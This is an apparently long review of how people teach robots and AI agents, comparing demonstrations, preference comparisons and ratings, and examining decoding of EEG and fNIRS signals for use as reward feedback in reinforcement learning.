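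Each person taught in four ways, in varying order, with five items for each. For the lander, the four ways were flying it with four keys, giving a recorded flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two flights, and using a slider to mark the best part of a flight. The caption versions were similar, except that people gave a demonstration by typing a caption. While they worked, people had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slower reactions indicated higher mental load.

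The table compares only demonstrating and comparing.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Comparing took longer | No significant difference |
| Mental effort, by own rating | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Reaction time to the circle | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstrating | Higher for demonstrating |
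| Which of the two people preferred | Demonstrating | Comparing |

The claim is false for the lander on every measure. Judging took longer partly because a judge watches two flights, whereas a demonstrator flies only one. Shorter clips, like those Christiano and colleagues used, would change this result, and the time for a demonstration on a real robot also includes resetting the scene.

However, Koppol and colleagues didn't report how well people flew, and they trained no agent on the results. A demonstration that ends in a crash can be quick and easy to give but nearly useless for training. People's confidence in their flights doesn't show that they flew well either, since they may feel sure of a flight because they controlled it. The experiment shows that demonstrating with simple controls can be pleasant and fast, but not that it teaches an agent more per minute.

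For the lander, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down was quicker than making a comparison, and people rated it as less effort. An error potential would have to improve on this button press, which is already one of the least demanding kinds of explicit feedback. Marking part of a flight took the longest and frustrated people the most. A neural signal that showed when something went wrong could therefore spare people the slow, frustrating work of searching a recording. However, these volunteers marked the best part of the flight rather than the mistakes, so the parallel is not exact.

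### Effort on a real robot arm

Demonstrating a task by moving a robot by hand takes more physical effort than stating preferences. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered preference questions about the simulated coffee task with 12 people from an earlier study who had physically guided a robot arm. Both groups filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for preferences and 31.7 for demonstrations.

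Overall workload was 17.4 for preferences and 24.2 for demonstrations, not a significant difference. Without physical demand, the averages are 20.1 and 22.7. Giving preferences thus took less physical effort than giving demonstrations, but there is little sign that it took less mental effort.

But the samples are too small to rule it out. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference in overall workload from 4 points in favour of demonstrations to about 18 in favour of preferences. The two groups also took part in separate studies, and the comparison covers only how hard the teaching felt, not how much the robot learned in the same amount of teaching time.

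Workload scores are also hard to combine across experiments. Hindemith and colleagues used a five-point version of the questionnaire, while Koppol and colleagues took single questions from several questionnaires. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), which compares three ways of giving demonstrations, uses a seven-point scale and counts dissatisfaction with one's own teaching as part of the workload. A half-point difference can therefore mean different things in different experiments.

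### Awkward controls and unhelpful demonstrations

In Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers who compared better than they demonstrated were using deliberately slippery controls, and controls can make a large difference. Maric, Zoric and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods*, asked 24 people to teach a robot to draw a simple pattern, both by guiding its arm and by drawing the pattern themselves with a virtual marker. Drawing was about eight times faster on average, produced better trajectories and involved half the workload. If the 30-second coffee demonstration became eight times faster, it would take less than 4 seconds, compared with the 15 seconds assumed for a comparison. How people demonstrate can therefore matter more than whether they demonstrate or compare.

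This advantage probably depends on the task. Drawing a line with a marker shows where the tool should go, but the coffee arm must also learn how firmly to hold the cup and which way to bend its elbow. A person moving their own hand doesn't show this directly.

Even with good controls, people don't necessarily know which demonstrations the learner needs. In two experiments with 30 and 36 people, Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, found that teachers had difficulty giving effective demonstrations. Feedback on their teaching improved its efficiency by 169–180% compared with unguided teachers. Guidance could, for example, prompt people to show how to recover from mistakes, which was largely missing from the laps in Ross and colleagues' kart game.

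These gains complicate any comparison between channels. A study that compares untrained demonstrators with well-designed preference questions will underrate demonstrations, and one that uses badly chosen questions will underrate preferences.

### Close calls and disagreement in preferences

People typically find preferences hard to give because the two options look alike. Ten of the 15 people who gave preferences in the cup-and-ball experiment thought they had made mistakes. Three of them said the movements were too similar, and six said they were unsure or found the attempts hard to judge. People giving preferences also replayed attempts more often than the raters did. The attempts tend to become harder to tell apart as training goes on, because the robot tries smaller and smaller variations.

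People also disagree with each other. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models that score language model output, students compared pairs of answers. They agreed on which was more helpful 70% of the time and on which was less harmful 86% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If one answer is truly better and people err independently, these rates mean that each person picks the more helpful answer about 82% of the time and the less harmful one about 92% of the time.

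In the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, an 82% chance corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.5. The formula treats every disagreement as a mistake, but people may want different things from an answer. If one person finds a short reply more helpful and another prefers a thorough one, averaging their labels produces a reward that matches neither person's preferences. Researchers can't distinguish such differences from carelessness using the labels alone, unless the same people answer the same questions again.

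### Better questions

How hard a comparison is depends on which pair the program shows. *CRED* (2026) describes a method for choosing pairs and tests it on tabletop and navigation tasks, with six questions per task. People found its questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than those from the other methods in the study.

Merker and colleagues separated the effect of the choice of pair from that of the question's wording. Twelve people each answered ten questions for each of two versions of the coffee task, under four conditions. In some conditions, the program chose pairs to resolve what earlier teaching had left unclear, such as how far to stay from the person at the desk. In others, it also told people to focus on that point. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects.

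Only the explanation reduced workload, while the choice of pair made no measurable difference. This differs from the result in *CRED*, but the studies used different tasks and different methods for choosing pairs.

The explanations left one volunteer unsure how much weight to give the highlighted feature compared with everything else, and another preferred to balance the features without help. In the simulations, programs that kept directing attention to a single feature eventually did worse than those that let the person judge the whole trajectory, because the answers no longer showed how to trade off that feature against the others.

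The teacher may also have to wait while the system finds a good pair. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several people complained about the wait. At that speed, ten minutes would yield at most 13 questions, however quickly the person answered. Faster computers or a prepared set of trajectories can reduce the delay, so it is weak evidence about preference feedback in general. It still counts as human time if the person has to wait.

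### Differences between teachers

People who can choose how to teach may not follow the order recommended in theory. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people taught a simulated robot arm three reaching tasks with a limited budget of demonstrations and evaluative feedback. They tended to give evaluative feedback earlier than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues' simulated agent asked for demonstrations first and comparisons later, which is roughly the reverse.

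People may have used their order because they wanted to see what the robot could do before deciding what to show it. That order looks wasteful, though, because a robot that can't yet reach the target does little that its teacher can praise. The results are preliminary and don't establish which order works better with real teachers. They also suggest that gender may influence teaching strategy, but a sample of 58 is too small for much confidence about that.

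*CHARM* (2025) argues that feedback depends on the characteristics of the person as well as on the agent's performance. The researchers ran their experiment with 46 people in the atrium of a university building. The volunteers in most of the other experiments were also young, with an average age of about 25 in the cup-and-ball study, 24 in Merker and colleagues' study of preferences and 27 in the lunar lander and caption study. People with less practice at video games, or with limited strength or movement, might find giving demonstrations much harder than these volunteers did.

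Preferences and ratings may also differ in ways that only appear in longer sessions. A cup-and-ball session lasted about seven minutes, whereas training each Atari agent took 5,500 comparisons, or about four and a half hours even at three seconds an answer. Hindemith and colleagues expect preferences to become easier and less annoying than ratings over longer periods, but they didn't test this. The opposite is also possible, since each preference requires watching twice as many clips as a rating.

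## How accurately brain and body signals can be read

With sensors, people don't have to answer questions, but a program has to infer their answers from noisy recordings. The program learns to do this from labelled examples, and the choice of labels matters as much as the quality of the sensors.

### How the brain responds to an error

EEG electrodes measure the combined electrical activity of many nerve cells. They can time a change to within milliseconds but locate it only roughly in the brain. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of work on error-related potentials (ErrPs), whose timing depends partly on who made the error. After people press a wrong key, a negative peak appears over the front and centre of the scalp within 50 to 100 milliseconds, followed by a positive peak further back. If they learn only from feedback that a choice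 went badly, the negative peak comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback. When a machine misreads their command, the signal, compared with the response to a correct action, rises at about 200 milliseconds, dips at about 250 and rises again at about 320.

The task also affects the timing. In one experiment, six people monitored a moving cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. The peaks came at different times across the three tasks, but their size and overall shape were similar.

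ErrPs seem to reflect a gap between what people expected and what happened. Rare events also produce a brain response, so researchers tested whether rarity alone explained ErrPs by making a cursor go wrong on 40% or 50% of its moves. The ErrPs were smaller but still present. ErrPs can also occur when no rule is broken. In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (2021), they appeared when a robot arm's path around an object didn't match the viewer's preference, for example because it came too close.

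ErrPs tend to be smaller when people only watch a machine than when they control it. This is a drawback for training agents, because much of the appeal of using ErrPs is that the person only has to watch. Eye movements can also distort a decoder's results, because the electrodes pick them up and people's eyes follow the robot or cursor. If every error moves the cursor to the left, a decoder could score well by detecting leftward glances. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that eye movements had little influence in the studies that checked, but they recommend checking every time.

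### Slower signals

An fNIRS headband shines infrared light into the forehead and measures how much comes back, which depends on how much oxygen the blood is carrying. When a brain region works harder, the body sends it more oxygenated blood, but this response takes about 5 to 7 seconds to peak. In the coffee task, the short route takes 4 seconds, so the response to seeing the arm cross the laptop would peak after the cup had arrived. The signal therefore suits judgments of a whole attempt better than judgments of a single movement. fNIRS tolerates more movement than EEG and shows more precisely where brain activity occurs.

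Pulse, skin conductance, facial muscle activity and eye movements are easier to record than brain signals. Donoso (2026) suggests in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that they could indicate surprise, stress, attention, conflict or mental effort. But each measurement has many possible causes. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, whether from excitement or alarm. Pulse also changes with breathing and posture. Facial expressions give a better idea of whether a reaction is pleasant, but people may smile at a robot because its failure is funny. Gaze shows where someone is looking, but a person staring at a laptop may be worried about it or just reading the screen.

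These signals may be more useful together. Donoso proposes using eye tracking to work out which part of a text a person was reading when their brain responded.

### From a recording to a judgment

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) follows a typical procedure, using existing EEG recordings of 12 people who watched a robot make mistakes:

1. Record the signal. The EEG system had 32 channels and took 1,000 readings a second, later reduced to 256.
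2. Filter it. The researchers kept frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles per second, which removes slow drift and much of the electrical noise from muscles.
3. Cut it into windows. Each window lasted two seconds and started from a known event, so it contained 32 × 512 = 16,384 numbers.
4. Label the windows. A window counted as an error if the robot had made one in that trial.
5. Train a decoder. EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, learned to predict the label from the numbers.
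6. Calibrate the decoder to a new person with some of their own labelled recordings, or test whether it works without this step. The researchers did the latter, by training on all but one of the volunteers and testing on the one left out.

An fNIRS recording goes through similar steps, but with longer windows and only about five readings a second.

Accuracy measured on stored recordings can overstate how well a decoder would work live. Many studies clean up each reading with filters that use later readings, which a live system doesn't have yet. Cutting the signal into windows also requires a known starting moment, such as a cursor's jump from one square to the next. An arm that moves smoothly provides no such moment, so the decoder has to test one window after another, and each window adds another chance of a false alarm.

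### Reading errors from a new person's EEG

In *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) tested five decoders under conditions close to live use. They used only three electrodes and filters that use only past data, and they tested each decoder, without calibration, on people whose data it had not been trained on. Their score is the chance that a decoder rates a randomly chosen error as more error-like than a randomly chosen correct event, so 0.5 means guessing. The table gives the best decoder's average. For the last two rows, the decoder had to detect a target or an unrelated word instead of an error.

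| What people responded to | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Their own mistakes | 40 | 0.87 |
| A machine's errors, first dataset | 11 | 0.86 |
| A machine's errors, second dataset | 6 | 0.79 |
| A target among other stimuli | 40 | 0.72 |
| A word unrelated to the one before | 40 | 0.59 |

Decoders can therefore detect error responses fairly well in people whose data they weren't trained on, but can barely detect the response to a word that doesn't fit. This suggests that objections to the meaning of a text will be harder to read than reactions to a cursor going the wrong way, although the response to an ill-fitting word isn't disapproval. Scores varied between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for the first dataset of machine errors.

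To act on a reading, a system needs a threshold for how error-like a signal must be to count as an error. With a fixed threshold, one of the decoders was about 77% accurate on that dataset, with errors and correct events weighted equally. Early studies of machine errors reported about 80%. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), decoders running live averaged 73% to 74% on three tasks. Their accuracy stayed about the same during each experiment, even though the devices made fewer errors as they learned.

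As an agent improves, a decoder's error alarms become less reliable, even if the decoder's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80% of errors and 80% of correct events. If the agent gets half its moves wrong, 80% of the alarms are correct. If it gets only 5% of its moves wrong, about 17% are correct. Combining readings can help. With five independent readings of the same kind of event, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But the readings aren't independent if the person has stopped paying attention or never cared about that kind of error.

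Some false alarms may occur because the person disliked an action that the dataset counts as correct. Wyman and Hirshfield found that the brain responses behind false alarms looked more like real error responses than other responses to correct events did. In the first dataset of machine errors, these responses had a similar shape to real error responses but were smaller. However, random fluctuations that happen to look like an error response would produce the same pattern.

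Chavarriaga and colleagues cite decoders that worked as well several months after calibration as they had at first. They also report that people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes progressive paralysis, had ErrPs similar to those of healthy volunteers. In that study, using ErrPs to correct a brain-controlled spelling program added 0.37 bits per selection for six people with motor disabilities, compared with 0.73 for able-bodied people of similar age.

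### Reading an agent's performance from blood oxygen

Results with fNIRS are much weaker for new people. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people aged 19 to 27 at Tufts University and analysed data from 23 of them. The three simulated tasks were moving a block to a marked spot with a robot arm, the lunar lander game, and Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. In each session, people either watched an agent and reflected on how well it was doing or controlled it themselves with a keyboard or game controller. Each person took part in three or four of the six combinations of task and role, for two to five minutes each.

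The agents they watched started each attempt by playing well, but sometimes switched to playing badly for the rest of it. Bad play was either suboptimal or worst-case. A suboptimal lander usually came down outside the flags, and a worst-case one crashed. A suboptimal arm moved smoothly to the wrong place, while a worst-case one moved jerkily or dropped the block.

The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 5 to 7 seconds, with a new window starting every 1 or 2 seconds. They reduced each window to 48 numbers, such as the average and slope of each of eight signals. They used decoders to distinguish good play from bad, or to tell all three levels apart. The average F1 score was 67% for two levels and 46% for three, compared with 50% and 33% for guessing. The F1 score combines the share of a decoder's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

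Those averages come from decoders trained on other windows from the same people. The next table gives Santaniello and colleagues' results for one type of decoder, tested first on people whose data had not been used to train it, and then again after further training on a fifth of each new person's data.

| Task | Two levels, new person | Two levels, calibrated | Three levels, new person | Three levels, calibrated |
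|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, watching | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Robot arm, controlling | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Lunar lander, watching | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Lunar lander, controlling | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For new people, the decoders did no better than guessing on average. Calibration raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.55 for two levels and from 0.29 to 0.41 for three. The paper reports these relative gains as 17% and 41%, but the averages in the table imply 13% and 42%. Even after calibration, the two-level decoder was only slightly better than guessing. If a score of 0.55 means that 55% of readings are right, each reading carries about 0.007 bits, compared with 0.28 for a decoder that is right 80%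 of the time. An agent would need roughly 40 times as many readings to get the same information.

Calibration needed at most one minute of data, a fifth of a two- to five-minute session. But the data need labels, so somebody first has to show each new person behaviour already known to be good or bad.

Decoders trained and tested on a single person did far better, scoring 0.79 for two levels and 0.75 for three, but none of them worked on anyone else. Differences in people's brains and headband positions probably explain part of the gap, and the overlapping windows may explain another part. If a six-second window starts every second, neighbouring windows share five-sixths of their data and usually have the same label. A random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, so a decoder could score well just by matching them. The results for new people don't have this problem,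 so they are a better guide to accuracy.

The labels may also be badly timed. Each window's label came from the agent's behaviour at the window's last moment, but the blood response to that behaviour peaks 5 to 7 seconds later. A window that ends just as the lander starts to fail therefore counts as failure, even though it contains only the person's response to good play. This matters less when bad play lasts a long time.

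The researchers also tried to predict how far the agent's actions were from good ones on a continuous scale. The predictions explained about 80% of the variation for people whose data the decoders were trained on, but almost none for new people. Even after calibration, the best result for new people was 23%.

Results also depend heavily on the analysis. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), an earlier report from the same team, also used recordings from 25 people on these tasks but gave average scores of 77% for two levels and 72% for three. Using fewer summary numbers per window raised one type of decoder's score from 72% to 86%. If researchers try several versions of the analysis and report the best, some of the improvement will be due to chance.

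### Watching is easy, but boring

The volunteers in the Tufts study also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index. Controlling the agent was more demanding than watching it on nearly every scale, and controlling the lunar lander was especially so. Watching the lander and the bird demanded the least, and people described it as "boring". Santaniello and colleagues suspect that low engagement made the signals worse. The low effort that makes neural feedback attractive may therefore make it harder to read, which fits the finding that ErrPs shrink when people only watch.

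The workload comparison has two weaknesses. People always did the watching sessions first, so tiredness may have made controlling feel harder. The comparison also covers only watching and giving a demonstration, and leaves out thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, which Koppol and colleagues' volunteers found relatively easy to give.

### Satisfaction with generated images

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used EEG to read people's satisfaction with generated images, which they also reported explicitly. Ten volunteers each saw 130 images that a program had generated from written prompts, for a total of 1,300 trials. In each trial, they viewed the prompt and then the image, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. They then judged the image again, and the researchers excluded trials in which the two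 answers differed.

The best decoder, a large network that other researchers had already trained on a great deal of EEG data, predicted the answer with 80.7% accuracy. A simple classifier with hand-picked features did almost as well, at 77.9%. Both used the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude the movement itself. Accuracy was highest between one and two seconds before the press, and electrodes over the brain's movement areas contributed little, so the decoder was probably not just detecting that the hand was about to move.

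Excluding the inconsistent answers made the task easier. If people had been inconsistent on a quarter of all images and the decoder had done no better than chance on those, its overall accuracy would have been about 73%. The researchers argue that an undecided person doesn't produce a clear enough signal to decode. But a brain signal could have added the most in those cases, because the button press was unreliable.

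The researchers then used the decoder to improve images as people viewed them. If the decoder estimated that the person was probably dissatisfied, a language model that can interpret images criticised the picture and rewrote the prompt, and the generator made a new image. This continued until the decoder predicted satisfaction or the program reached a maximum number of rounds. The method changed only the prompts and did not train the generator.

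With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. But the researchers compared the final images only with the first attempts, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the EEG. Rewriting the prompts might have improved the images without it, and trying again would also have helped. If every new image had the same 65% chance of being satisfactory, and the decoder were right 80% of the time, about 88% of the images it accepted would be satisfactory. For the weakest generator, the same calculation gives a rise from 3% to at most 12%, but the actual figure was 28%, so better prompts probably caused much of that gain.

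A fair test would compare the system with one that makes the same number of rewrites without EEG, and with one that lets people press a button to ask for another attempt. The system is meant for people who can't press a button, but the researchers used a button press to locate the right two seconds of EEG.

### What a decoder learns to predict

A decoder learns to predict its labels, which may differ from the person's judgment. In the Tufts study, the labels came from the agent's behaviour. For the continuous scale, a program compared each action with what ten near-optimal policies would have done. Nobody asked the volunteers whether the agent was playing well, and someone might have missed a small mistake or enjoyed a reckless manoeuvre that happened to work.

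Suppose the coffee arm's designers label every crossing of the laptop as an error, but the person watching has c = 1 and prefers the short route. The decoder is then trained on this person's approval with the label "error". If most other people object to the crossing, it will misread this person. If many people approve, it may stop relying on approval and use anything else that happens during a crossing, such as the eyes following the arm across the screen. Either way, its accuracy score would measure how well it recovers the designers' opinion. If the agent needs only that opinion, the designers could give it the labels directly, without using a headset.

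Labelling by button press solves this problem, but the decoder then learns to predict the press. Such a decoder is useful if it can later replace the button, but it doesn't show that the brain signal contains information that the press doesn't.

A decoder can also pick up information about the task instead of the person. Fiederer, Völker and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Brain-Computer-Interfacing for Human-Compliant Robots*, had three people continuously rate a robot arm with a thumbstick while sensors recorded their EEG, heartbeat and breathing. The position of the robot's hand usually predicted the ratings best, with correlations of up to 0.87, while EEG, heartbeat and breathing predicted them poorly. Position worked well because all three people disliked some of the same things, such as the hand hovering behind their head. Three people are far too few for a general conclusion about EEG,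 but the experiment shows why every decoder should be compared with a model that uses only task data. If that model predicts equally well, the sensors may not be adding anything.

### A robot arm and a wine glass

Iwane, Billard and Millán (2023), in *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance*, come closest to separating a personal judgment from an objective error. Seventeen people each watched a robot arm move past a wine glass about 400 times, sometimes uncomfortably close. They held a joystick and released it when they thought the arm might hit the glass, which they did on 27% of trials. A decoder trained on each person's EEG distinguished these trials from the rest with a score of 0.86, on the same scale as Wyman and Hirshfield's.

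For each person, the researchers then fitted a simple rule that used a path's length and its closest distance to the glass to predict whether the person would accept it. They fitted one version to the joystick releases and another to the decoder's output, and tested both on the person's actual releases.

| Source of the rule | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The person's own joystick | 92.2% |
| The person's own EEG | 89.9% |
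| Another person's joystick | 89.7% |
| Another person's EEG | 88.1% |

A rule that accepted every path would have been right about 73% of the time, so the EEG carried a lot of information about which paths people accepted. A person's own EEG was a better guide than someone else's, but it was worse than their own joystick and hardly better than another person's joystick. The rules mostly captured a caution that everybody shared.

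The EEG rule also depended on joystick labels, because its decoder had learned from the same person's releases. The program also needed the release to choose which half-second of EEG to examine. For paths that a person accepted, it used that person's average release time on other trials. The releases don't seem to have caused the brain response, since it was similar in seven other people who did the task without a joystick and gave their opinions afterwards. But a system without a joystick would still have to find the right half-second by itself.

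This test couldn't have shown that EEG was better than the joystick, because it used the joystick releases as the ground truth. Any disagreement counted as an EEG error, even if the person had let go by mistake.

### Could brain data reveal what people can't report?

Some researchers hope that brain signals will do more than replace button presses as feedback. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) considers whether neural data could give AI systems richer training signals than people's choices and text do. Donoso makes the most ambitious argument, that everything people deliberately say or do originates in the brain, so their behaviour reflects only part of what happens there. A brain recording is also incomplete, but it may capture some of what behaviour leaves out, such as doubts, effort or rejected alternatives.

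Donoso proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", which adds a term to the usual objective for training language models:

average of r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − λ · KL(π, π_ref)

B is a brain signal related to how much the person values answer y to prompt x, and α sets its weight. As before, r is the reward learned from people's stated preferences, and the last term keeps the policy close to the original model. People would never see most training answers, so a second model would have to predict B for those. Donoso also suggests using signs of confidence to weight the ratings. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiment.

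The label problem applies to B. If the program that computes B learned from people's ratings, B is mostly a noisier copy of r, and the new term counts the same opinion twice. Such a program might still help if people's button presses contain random slips. A decoder trained on thousands of presses can average these out and may be right on some trials where the person pressed the wrong button. But if people never press the button for a certain kind of problem, the decoder won't learn to detect that problem either.

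Besides ratings, Donoso points to brain regions that neuroscientists already associate with reward and value. One of the most important, the ventral striatum, lies deep in the brain. EEG mainly records the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and fNIRS reaches only its surface. Functional MRI can measure the whole brain, but people have to lie still in an expensive scanner. Adding EEG to a labelling session might cost little, as Donoso says, but it would miss most of the signals that make the proposal interesting. Activity in a region can also have several causes, so it doesn't prove that a person is valuing something.

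The argument's plausibility depends on why people can't report an evaluation. For a paralysed person with a clear opinion, the only obstacle is expressing it, so a decoder trained on reportable opinions would be enough. Other people may have an opinion that doesn't fit the question, such as a mild worry about a route they still prefer. Neural signals could capture this, but so could a slider or a comment box.

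Evaluations are hardest to read when the person isn't aware of them. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that both the negative and the positive peaks of the error response vary with people's awareness of the error. The signal may therefore be weakest for the errors that people can't report.

Even a clear reaction that someone doesn't report may not be a better guide to what they want than what they say. A patient can flinch at a needle and still want the injection, and someone might tense up when a robot moves quickly but prefer a fast robot once they get used to it. An agent trained on these first reactions would learn to avoid things people want.

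### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether brain signals contain useful information that people leave out of their answers, researchers need a measure of what people want that is independent of both. They could use a considered judgment that the same person makes later. Volunteers wearing EEG caps would watch clips of the coffee arm at normal speed and press a button for "fine" or "bad". A week later, they would watch the clips again, slowly and from several angles, and decide which of the arm's actions they would accept in their own homes.

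The decoder's training data shouldn't include the first button presses. Since error-related potentials (ErrPs) look similar across tasks, researchers could train the decoder on EEG recorded while people watch a cursor make unmistakable errors, then apply it to the coffee clips. Suppose a person marks 200 clips as fine, but the decoder detects an ErrP for 40 of them. If the person later rejects 12 of those 40 (30%) but only 8 of the other 160 (5%), the EEG will have predicted some changes of mind that the first button presses didn't show.

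That still wouldn't be enough, because information that is easier to collect might predict the same thing. For example, the arm may have come closer to the laptop in those 40 clips, or the person may have taken longer to press the button. The researchers should first predict the later judgments from the arm's path, the first answer, its reaction time and a quick confidence rating, and then check whether adding the EEG improves predictions for new people and new clips. As a control, they could swap EEG recordings between clips with similar paths and the same first answer. If the swapped recordings help just as much, the improvement doesn't come from the person's reaction to the particular clip.

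Clips that people disagree about would be especially informative. If two people watch the same crossing and only one objects, a decoder that correctly predicts each person's later judgment can't be relying on the video alone.

None of the decoding studies above ran this test. To measure added value as well, a study would need a second group that spent the same total time giving more labels or watching each clip twice.

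## Agents trained on brain and body signals

A decoder that is right 70% of the time is unreliable for any single action, but an agent can average out much of the noise over hundreds of readings. How well this works depends on how the learning algorithm uses the readings and how often the agent still makes mistakes. It also depends on whether the person was reacting to that agent, since some researchers train agents on recordings of people who watched a different robot.

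### Four ways to use a decoded signal

The most common approach adds the signal to the reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use

total reward = task reward + α · (0.5 − p)

where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person saw an error, and α is the weight of the feedback. With α = 0.3, a reading of p = 0.7 takes 0.06 off the reward for that step. Other researchers subtract p or add 1 − p instead. These versions differ only by a constant at each step, but the constant matters when one route takes longer than another.

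To see why, suppose we divide the coffee routes into half-second windows. The short route has eight windows, four of them above the laptop, and the long route has 14, none of them above the laptop. Suppose also that each alarm subtracts one point from the agent's score and nothing else affects it. With a decoder that is right 80% of the time, the short route raises 4 alarms on average and the long one 2.8, so the agent learns to take the long route. With a decoder that is right 60% of the time, the short route still raises 4, but the long one raises 5.6 because its extra windows produce extra false alarms, so the agent learns to take the short route over the laptop.

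Centring the reward on 0.5 fixes this but causes the opposite problem. Each harmless window now earns a small positive reward on average, so the 9-second detour scores higher than the long route, and lingering over an empty stretch of desk scores higher than both. The cleanest correction is to subtract the decoder's false-alarm rate, so that harmless windows average zero. This requires a good estimate of the rate, which must also stay constant.

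A second approach changes the value target. Many algorithms learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The decoder can raise this target for actions it classifies as good and lower it for the others. Adding a fixed bonus to the target is algebraically equivalent to adding it to the reward, so any difference in results must come from the size of the bonus or from how the program calculates it.

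The signal can also set replay priority. Many agents store past steps in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly, and the signal can determine which steps they revisit most often. This does not change the rewards, so a decoding error mostly wastes training time.

Finally, the decoded signal can train a rough first policy, which ordinary reinforcement learning then refines on a sparse reward. The rough policy only has to reach the goal occasionally, to give the agent some successes to learn from. The decoder's mistakes then slow learning but have less influence on the final behaviour. This works only if the sparse reward describes what the person wants.

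### Most alarms become false as the agent improves

If a fraction e of the agent's actions are errors, and the decoder is right with probability q about errors and correct actions alike, the share of alarms that are real is

e·q / [e·q + (1 − e)(1 − q)]

With an 80% accurate decoder and an agent that gets 5% of its actions wrong, every 1,000 actions produce 40 real alarms and 190 false ones, so about 17% of alarms are real, as calculated earlier.

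| Actions that are errors | Real alarms, 80% decoder | Real alarms, 95% decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 20% | 50% | 83% |
| 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 1% | 4% | 16% |

False alarms do the most damage in a system that acts on each alarm, for example by stopping the arm, because it would interrupt 190 good actions to catch 40 bad ones. An agent that treats alarms as penalties is less vulnerable. The average penalty is 0.8 points for a wrong action and 0.2 for a right one, however rare errors are, so the agent can still tell them apart once it has several readings of each in similar situations.

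As the agent improves, a person watching it sees fewer errors in the same amount of time. At one action every 1.5 seconds, watching 1,000 actions takes 25 minutes. That session contains 500 errors when the agent is bad and 10 when it is good. Neural feedback should therefore help most early in training, unless the agent can identify the moments when it is still likely to be wrong.

### From small grids to robot arms

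The early experiments were small. In 2015 Iturrate and colleagues used live error potentials to teach devices simple tasks. Poole and Lee credit the name "intrinsic interactive" reinforcement learning to 2017 work by Su Kyoung Kim and colleagues. Akinola and colleagues then used decoded EEG to train a rough policy for a navigation task and refined it with a sparse reward. However, their method required feedback on every action.

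Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to reduce how much people had to watch. Five people watched an agent play three simple grid games at one move every 1.5 seconds. In one version, they watched throughout training, and the agent received a penalty whenever the decoder detected an error potential. In the other, they watched 10 or 20 complete games before training began. The program used their decoded responses to fit an extra reward function, whose weight shrank exponentially during training.

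With 20 games, the second method needed about 506 readings (13 minutes of watching) for a 10 × 10 maze, compared with about 2,070 (52 minutes) for feedback at every step. Training was 2.25 times as fast as without feedback. The second method also learned faster than feedback at every step, probably because it modelled the decoder's mistakes. A decoder trained on an egg-catching game also worked on the maze without recalibration, scoring 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing.

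The results for feedback at every step must have come from reusing recorded responses, not from people watching the agent learn. Sessions lasted less than 15 minutes, long enough for at most 600 moves.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, went further by asking for feedback only when the agent was unsure. Their agent keeps a running count of the evidence that an action is good or bad. Its confidence is

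evidence / (evidence + 2)

so it starts at zero and reaches 0.5 after two units of evidence. Above a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5, the simulated robot moves at full speed without asking. Below it, the robot slows down so that the person can react. This also eases the problem of false alarms. If 30% of the moves the agent is unsure about are errors, 63% of an 80% decoder's alarms will be real.

The agent kept a second memory containing only the readings that agreed with its own confident predictions. In simulations with feedback that was right 60% of the time, the readings in this memory were right 80% of the time. This filter improved learning in these tests, but it could also reinforce wrong predictions that the agent was confident about.

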